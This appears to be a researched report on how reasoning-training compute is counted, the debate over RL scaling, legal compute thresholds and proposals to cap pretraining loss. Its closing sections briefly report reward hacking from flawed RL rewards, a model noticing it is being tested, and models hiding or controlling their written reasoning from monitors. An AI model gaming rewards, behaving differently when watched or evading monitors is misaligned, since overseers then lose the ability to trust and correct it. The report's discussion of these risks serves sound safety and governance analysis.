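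To estimate GPT-5's total training compute, Epoch AI assumed that RL used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining. At 10%, convergence is still some way off, while at 200%, RL makes up two thirds of the total. The range spans a factor of 20, or about five months of growth at the o1-to-o3 rate. The total is much less uncertain, ranging only from 1.1 to 3 times the pretraining compute.

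DeepSeek's December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. For R1, the reported 147,000 chip-hours come to 5.5% of V3's pretraining hours. If the two percentages have the same basis, the share grew by a factor of at least 1.8 in a little over ten months, while tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied it by more than 300. "More than 10%" is a lower limit, but DeepSeek would probably have said so if the share had reached 100%. DeepSeek has fewer chips than its American competitors, so this is weak evidence about them. The figure also covers all post-training and could refer to money or chip time, so RL's share of the FLOP may be much lower.

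In 2026, Cursor's Composer 1.5 used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining its base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, concludes from this and some less specific examples that post-training now exceeds pretraining at the leading labs. Cursor's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute can't show that, because it depends on the size of the base model as much as on the amount of RL. A company that builds on a small base model can pass 100% with a modest RL run.

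The forecast is also ambiguous for a reason unrelated to RL, because compute had grown faster for the largest training runs than for the best models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that figure stays fixed, reasoning training starting from 10²³ FLOP reaches it in 11 months rather than 15. Fourfold growth a year from 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken the largest runs to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026, but according to Kaplan, most of that year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, apparently with RL included.

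The forecast was right that RL would stop being a small addition, at least at xAI and Cursor. Its date is almost impossible to check because the growth rate came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has never published the compute for them. Epoch AI's expectation had also changed a little by September 2025, when the GPT-5 essay predicted that the rapid growth of post-training would last not much more than another year.

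### Reasoning training as a ninefold gain

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. This ratio, which they call the compute-equivalent gain, was about nine on GPQA Diamond. For Claude models, they found values from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

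The calculation divides by the compute of the model without reasoning training, so it leaves out the compute of reasoning training itself. Ho and Berg think this extra is small, most likely less than 20% for the reasoning models they looked at. The joint essay puts the extra for o1 below 10%. If the extra is a fraction a of the original compute, the gain per unit of training compute is

9 ÷ (1 + a)

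A ninefold gain falls to 8.2 if reasoning training adds 10% to compute and to 7.5 if it adds 20%, so the boundary hardly matters for early reasoning models. If model A had the same ninefold gain, it would fall to 8.6 counting only RL and to 8.1 counting mid-training as well. If a model's reasoning training took as much compute as its pretraining, the gain would be 4.5, and at eight times as much there would be no gain left. The ninefold figure describes reasoning training when it took little compute, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for Grok 4 or Composer.

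The GPT-5 essay puts a similar figure in dollars. In its example, a model has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training would do as well, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. If the $2 million pays only for RL, and generating traces and mid-training on reasoning text cost another $18 million, the total would be $40 million and the saving about fivefold rather than ninefold. Epoch AI itself asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute for training a larger model that wrote its data.

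A bigger difficulty is that o1 also thinks for longer when it answers. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that the two effects were about equal. The gains multiply, so an equal split of a ninefold gain is a factor of three from each. If o1 resembled Claude in this respect, its training alone would have been worth three times the pretraining compute, or 2.5 times after allowing for 20% extra.

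The gain also varies by test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, the gain on a mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord's argument rests on the slopes of two graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both plot the model's AIME score against compute on a logarithmic axis. One is for RL compute and the other is for inference compute, meaning the compute a model uses to answer a question. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%.

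The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. From this Ord derives the rule that 10,000 times as much RL improves performance about as much as 100 times as much inference. The halved slope has better support than the exact figure of 10,000. If a hundredfold increase in RL adds 33 points, a 60-point rise requires about 4,300 times as much RL. On the launch chart for o3, the score climbs from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, which implies about 7,400 times as much RL for the same 60-point rise.

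Ord finds the same pattern when comparing finished models. o3 was trained with ten times the RL compute of o1 and needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o3. OpenAI hasn't said how much it used, so this second comparison doesn't test the rule.

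Ord also uses Ho and Berg's data to examine what RL does, comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the version it probably came from. When both write answers of the same length, the reasoning model is only slightly better. It does much better overall because it can make good use of answers about 30 times as long, which whoever runs the model has to pay for every time. Most of the benefit of RL therefore comes with a running cost that grows with use, unlike the one-off cost of training.

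Developers have hardly noticed the inefficiency so far because they started with so little RL. If reasoning training grew from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute between o1 and o3, that tenfold increase raised total training compute by only 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expected one or two more jumps after GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

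Ord's most dramatic estimate is that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 had about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. According to two earlier estimates, one from board games, a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Ord then doubles the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, to get from inference to RL. The result deserves little weight because small changes in the exponents change it so much. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold steps as inference instead of twice as many, the million would become about 32,000.

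It also isn't clear why the slope should be so shallow. Ord links it to RL providing less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction, but a constant disadvantage would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope. Longer rollouts are a more likely explanation. If their length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps.

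### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that RL helps largely through longer outputs but disputes that the running costs will last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at a five- to tenfold fall per year. At the fast end, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Costs may fall more slowly in real use than on benchmarks, because distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle.

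Epoch AI objects that Ord read the slopes from a few data points on charts whose compute figures OpenAI had removed. Ord's paper partly answers this with a later version of the o1 graphs, which gives relative amounts of compute and confirms the hundredfold range, but the small number of points is still a problem. Epoch AI's better objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of plain GRPO, though with far less compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's RL line would make it as steep as the inference line and reduce Ord's figure of 10,000 to about 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so its early charts may be a poor guide to later models.

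Both sides count only the compute used since RL began, and Ord's slope depends on this. Suppose that the hundredfold increase in o1's RL was from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP, and that SFT and trace generation took a constant 10²² FLOP. If we include them, total compute rises only tenfold, from 1.1 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The same 33 points now come from a tenfold increase, so RL looks slightly better than inference, at 30 points, though the model and its training haven't changed. After another hundredfold increase in RL, the constant part would be a tiny share of the total, and the slope would fall back to about half of that 33 points. Ord's narrow axis is therefore the right one for estimating how much compute further gains from RL would take, but it can't show how much of the reasoning ability depended on other training.

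Epoch AI's reply has the opposite weakness. Epoch AI expects better and more varied tasks to have improved the slope since o3, but creating those tasks takes compute that the RL-only count leaves out. Better preparation before RL could also steepen the curve, as longer pretraining did in Shen and colleagues' chess models, and on an RL-only axis this would look like more efficient RL. Part of the fall in running costs also depends on compute outside the count. Epoch AI's main example of how small models get cheaper is training them on a frontier model's reasoning traces. Such a student may have an RL-only count of zero, like model B, but its teacher still needed RL. If that RL becomes too expensive to scale, as Ord expects, there will eventually be no better traces to train students on.

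### Why progress sped up

Epoch AI reports that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. These started growing 40% faster in October 2024. Developers changed several things at once, so the faster growth can't confidently be attributed to RL.

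Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in RL. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on the first three measures, so the analysis is better evidence that progress sped up than that reasoning models caused it.

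The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, because the estimated date of the change, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. Estimates of when a trend changed can easily be off by that much, but if the date is right, something other than reasoning models was already contributing to the change.

SemiAnalysis makes the strongest case for RL. It reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all the gains over 18 months came from post-training and more RL compute. Kaplan's figures, as oaoage reports them, fit this account for o1 and o3. Pretraining loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3 (0.904 to 0.902), while the capability index rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Ho and Berg thought it quite possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1 instead, but with losses this close, the base model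 can't explain much of the gain. SFT, RL and longer answers could all have contributed, and the figures don't separate their effects.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) attributes most of the gain to models using more compute when they answer, chiefly through the long reasoning traces that RL taught them to write. This is close to Ord's view, while Ho and Berg of Epoch AI split the gain about evenly between training and longer thinking. They disagree with Ord although both analyses use the same data on Claude, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Ho and Berg count the benefit of those extra tokens under training, while Ord, who compares models at equal length, counts it under inference. At 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the extra tokens would be worth about 9 to 14 points on an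 AIME-like test.

Neither split can be complete, because RL and longer answers depend on each other much as SFT and RL do. Epoch AI notes in its reply to Ord that RL lets models do some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. RL and longer answers would each have helped much less without the other.

Compute figures for each stage would at least narrow down what drove the acceleration. If it was growing RL compute, progress should slow once RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute. If it was better data and methods, progress could continue without much more compute. A developer that moved reasoning data from SFT into mid-training might improve its models with no change in RL, and only a count that covers more than RL would reflect the move.

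Outsiders don't have these figures for most of the models concerned. When a model's training compute is unknown, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores, but it doesn't do this for o1 and o3, because their extra thinking changes the relation between compute and scores. Even if the method worked for them, its estimates couldn't be used to explain the scores they came from.

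## Compute thresholds in law and proposed limits on training

Several laws single out AI models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. A forecaster who is unsure what to count can publish a range, but a model has to fall on one side of a legal threshold or the other. The thresholds apply to total training compute, so classifying a worked solution as mid-training or SFT data doesn't affect the result. The result can change if the total includes the compute used to generate traces and to train the model that generated them.

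### What the rules include

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the total covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL clearly fits this description, though it isn't one of the listed examples.

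The recital doesn't mention a teacher's training either, and its wording is less helpful in deciding whether that training counts. Training a teacher only to write data for one student is arguably intended to enhance that student, whereas training a teacher as a product in its own right is not.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training used, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

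California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. That version also covered any model distilled from a model above the threshold, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The table below shows the bill as first passed because its distillation clause is the most direct attempt to deal with teacher models.

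President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order didn't specify which operations to count. A joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers treats the total as pretraining plus post-training compute, excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data.

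| Rule | Threshold | SFT | RL | Trace generation | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Included | Included by implication | Included | Not mentioned |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Included | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York bill, June 2025 | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised | Separate test for distilled models |
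| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Included, on Epoch AI's reading | Included, on Epoch AI's reading | Left out, on Epoch AI's reading | Not mentioned |

The EU total is therefore close to the reasoning compute count that includes trace generation, plus pretraining and mid-training compute. California's total is close to the RL-plus-SFT count, plus pretraining and mid-training compute.

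### A distilled model under each rule

Suppose model B differs from model A only in having a much stronger teacher, with 400 billion active parameters and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Because this teacher is ten times as large as A's, it uses ten times as much compute to write the traces.

| Included so far | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | 3.84 × 10²⁴ |
| SFT | 3.84 × 10²⁴ |
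| Trace generation | 3.88 × 10²⁴ |
| The teacher's training | 2.04 × 10²⁶ |

B is far below California's threshold, and would be even if trace generation counted. In the EU, B has enough compute to be a general-purpose model, but well under the 10²⁵ FLOP that would create a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it on other grounds. Whether trace generation counts looks like the main difference between the European and Californian rules, but including it raises B's total by less than 1%. Including the teacher would multiply the total by more than 50 and put B above both thresholds.

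The New York bill would have treated B differently, though the outcome depends on what B's compute cost includes. If pretraining and mid-training count, B is covered, because they cost about $7 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per H100 hour. B isn't covered if only the distillation counts, since that costs less than $200,000 even if the chips run at 10% utilisation while generating the traces.

A clause like this depends only on whether the teacher was above the threshold, so no one has to divide the teacher's compute among its students. But the student's developer often won't know whether the teacher was above it, especially if the traces come from a public dataset generated by several models.

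The EU's one-third rule matters if B's developer downloaded the base model from another company. SFT and trace generation together take about 1% as much compute as the base's training, so B's developer wouldn't become the provider of a new model. Model A's developer wouldn't either, since A's SFT, trace generation and RL come to about 4%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would easily exceed the one-third threshold. If Cursor did 85% of the model's training and Moonshot 15%, the modification took almost six times as much compute as the original training. California's definition counts the original run and later changes together, so it doesn't matter how the training was divided between companies.

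So a company can greatly improve a model's reasoning without becoming its provider in the EU, as long as it uses SFT or a modest amount of RL. This helps small companies that adapt existing models, which is presumably part of the rule's purpose. But it means the rule applies to companies based on how much they train a model rather than how much they change its abilities.

### The case against a plain sum

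Many of these rules were written when a model's pretraining was a fair indicator of its abilities. According to Epoch AI's joint essay, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that governments in the US, the EU, the UK and China still relied largely on the assumption that more pretraining leads to more capable models, while developers were turning to reasoning.

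The joint essay objects that a plain sum gives every FLOP the same weight. It argues that performance would hardly have changed if OpenAI had spent o1's extra compute on more pretraining for GPT-4o. Suppose pretraining a model takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reasoning training adds a tenth of that. The total is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. But with Ho and Berg's ninefold gain, the model would do about as well on GPQA Diamond as one with 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, which is far above the threshold. Part of that gain comes from longer thinking when the model answers, which no training threshold includes.

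The essay also lists compute that the rules miss altogether, such as compute for reward models and teachers. Another example is the compute spent on Moonshot's Kimi K2 when models generated practice environments for it, including tools, tasks and grading criteria. Even the EU's rule on synthetic data doesn't clearly cover such environments. Models can also gain abilities after training. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files and tools, with no further training.

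The essay notes that lawmakers could lower the thresholds from time to time if better pretraining methods were the only problem. New kinds of training make this harder, because nobody knows how much each kind contributes or how they interact. The experiments on dividing the gain among stages support this. A law that gave RL a higher weight than pretraining would have to specify that weight, but the right weight would change with the base model, the SFT data and the test.

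The same writers still think compute thresholds are useful. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures can be compared between companies. A benchmark score can't be measured until the model exists. The writers also expected the most capable models to remain among those with the most training compute. A threshold could then be used to choose which models to examine, without predicting the results.

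This defence is reasonable for a first filter, but it depends on strong models having high compute totals, and Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that some do not.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, many of them much less. Some of these advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he thought a 10²⁶ threshold alone would probably miss capable models. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

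By comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, released in early 2025, is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator who examined only models above 10²⁶ FLOP would pick out Grok 3 but miss more capable Claude models released a year or more later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

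McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes RL and other post-training settles the largest uncertainty about it. Several others remain:

- **The models.** "Most" leaves room for exceptions among the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **Trace generation.** If a model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its synthetic data took another 25%, as for Microsoft's phi-4, the total would reach 10²⁶.
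- **Teachers.** Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. The smaller model's total could then be low because the larger one's training isn't in it.
- **Number format.** Anthropic hasn't said whether it trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

The last point matters mostly to people who estimate training compute from hardware. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's speed, and Nesov puts the gain at 4.4 times for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Nesov had guessed that training the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit numbers, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that it used 16-bit numbers and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. California's definition counts every operation equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold in half the chip time.

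机器之心's account of Kaplan's post is weak evidence that Anthropic counts synthetic data, such as generated traces, separately from the training run. It says that compute is still essential to AI research because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it, but that the total for a single run no longer determines what a model can do. The evidence is weak because the same sentence lists RL, which McCandlish says is included in the run.

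The disclosure may matter more for international agreements than for national laws. backslashN cites Plan A, which would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, more clusters are large enough and some could escape monitoring. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods discovered in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, an equally capable model would now take 10²⁶. Even on this more reassuring estimate, a fixed threshold no longer covers a model as capable as one it would have covered a year earlier.

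Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. This suggests that a fair number of Claude models were trained with compute between the two thresholds. SB 53 provides a procedure for such changes by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. But a threshold of 10²⁵ still wouldn't cover model B with its frontier teacher, at 3.88 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

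### Limiting the loss instead

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting what training achieves, as measured by pretraining loss, rather than the compute it uses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers compare models by this loss and use it in shared safety standards.

The loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen:

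loss = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and one given a very low probability adds a lot. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%. Perplexity expresses the same measurement, and its logarithm is the loss.

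OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

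Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to exceed a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example of such a milestone was a successor to the current method of reading a model's reasoning traces for signs of misconduct.

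Loss has some advantages over both compute and benchmarks. It reflects better methods, which a compute threshold doesn't, and it saturates more slowly than most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, which 机器之心 gives as one of Pachocki's reasons, since some dangerous abilities may appear during RL. But a measurement taken before RL can't detect anything RL adds.

### Nearly equal loss, different ability

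Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures and an argument based partly on OpenAI's own data. He set the published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports these pairs:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

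A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that the loss usually sets a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum, so a model with a higher loss may still be capable.

OpenAI's other models support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That may be slightly overstated, because better pretraining methods can also let a developer reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model, and these figures wouldn't show that progress. It could also have made long reasoning traces affordable.

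The figures also don't show how much compute the gains took. Josh You reads OpenAI's chart as showing that o3 had ten times the reasoning compute of o1, and o3 scores 6.5 points higher here. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was 15.5 points, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many FLOP that step took or how much of that compute went to SFT.

Pachocki had partly anticipated the objection. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that his post named: comparison between companies, distance from practical safety tests, progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low the loss can go. Kaplan's figures rule out a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't quite proposed that, since he also wanted other measurements. The figures do show how heavily a limit would have to rely on those other measurements.

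### Comparing and manipulating the loss

Companies split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 16%. If the word is a single token, it adds 1.83 to the total loss. If the word is two tokens, each with a probability of 40%, the total is the same but the average per token is 0.92, even though the model hasn't predicted the word any better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and one way would be to divide by the number of characters instead.

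Anthropic and OpenAI also measured their models on different text. Anthropic's losses range from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心, while OpenAI's are all above 0.7. Faisal explains that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable. A shared limit would need a shared test text, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could produce fairly easily.

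Manipulation of the loss is a harder problem. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this, but perhaps not a subtler version. Kaplan mentions that changing the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or adding training objectives, could raise the loss without harming the finished model. Developers would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers never use the base model. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

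A FLOP total is harder to manipulate in this way because whether an operation took place is a matter of fact. But a company can still move compute outside the definition, for instance by having a separate model write more of the training data.

### A sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI had published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased November model, which had reached a loss of 0.732.

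If the faster rate continued, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to a limit of 0.70 in two and a half months. At the earlier rate, it would take almost a year and a half.

On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation than a lasting change of pace. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it released a new base model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved the problems, it could apply all of that research at once and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. The loss would then fall quickly for a while and slow down again. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that other explanations have to do better. The explanation fits SemiAnalysis's account of OpenAI using GPT-4o as its base for 18 months.

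The measurement could also explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test used a small amount of text, as OpenAI acknowledges. Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that an error in OpenAI's test explains the whole acceleration.

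According to 机器之心, METR put the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, with no comparable change in the capability index. So a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. RL may have already provided some of the ability that better pretraining would otherwise have added, as with RLP, whose lead shrank after post-training. The published figures can't confirm this.

### Where a limit on pretraining would push developers

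Kaplan's other main objection is that companies that couldn't lower the pretraining loss any further would probably take smaller base models and put much more RL on top. They might even move next-token prediction into the RL stage, which is technically possible because methods such as RLP already apply RL to ordinary text. A developer could stop pretraining just above the limit, measure the loss, and then train the model on the remaining text in what it calls the RL stage.

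A threshold on total compute is harder to avoid by relabelling training stages. California's definition counts both pretraining and RL, so if a developer moves text from one to the other, the compute used to train on it still counts towards the total. But because a plain sum doesn't distinguish between kinds of training, it is also a poor guide to capability.

Kaplan argues that the shift to RL would also make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the reward of even one can teach a model to pursue a high score by improper means. As evidence, he published results from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. 机器之心 gives the scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

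| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. The comparison varies the base model rather than the amount of RL, so it doesn't directly test whether a small base model with very heavy RL would behave worse.

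Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he thinks stronger pretraining will also improve the models that do the monitoring, and that limiting pretraining while leaving RL free is the greater danger. There is little public evidence on which risk is greater.

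Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, still favour a limit on loss because it would slow development and could become part of a wider agreement. But they think current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. Such an AI could help build stronger ones despite the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended.

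According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes three measures in place of a single limit: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. None of these measures depends on where reasoning training begins or who wrote the traces. However, a developer can plan compute in advance but can't know a model's capability score until it has been trained, so Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning.
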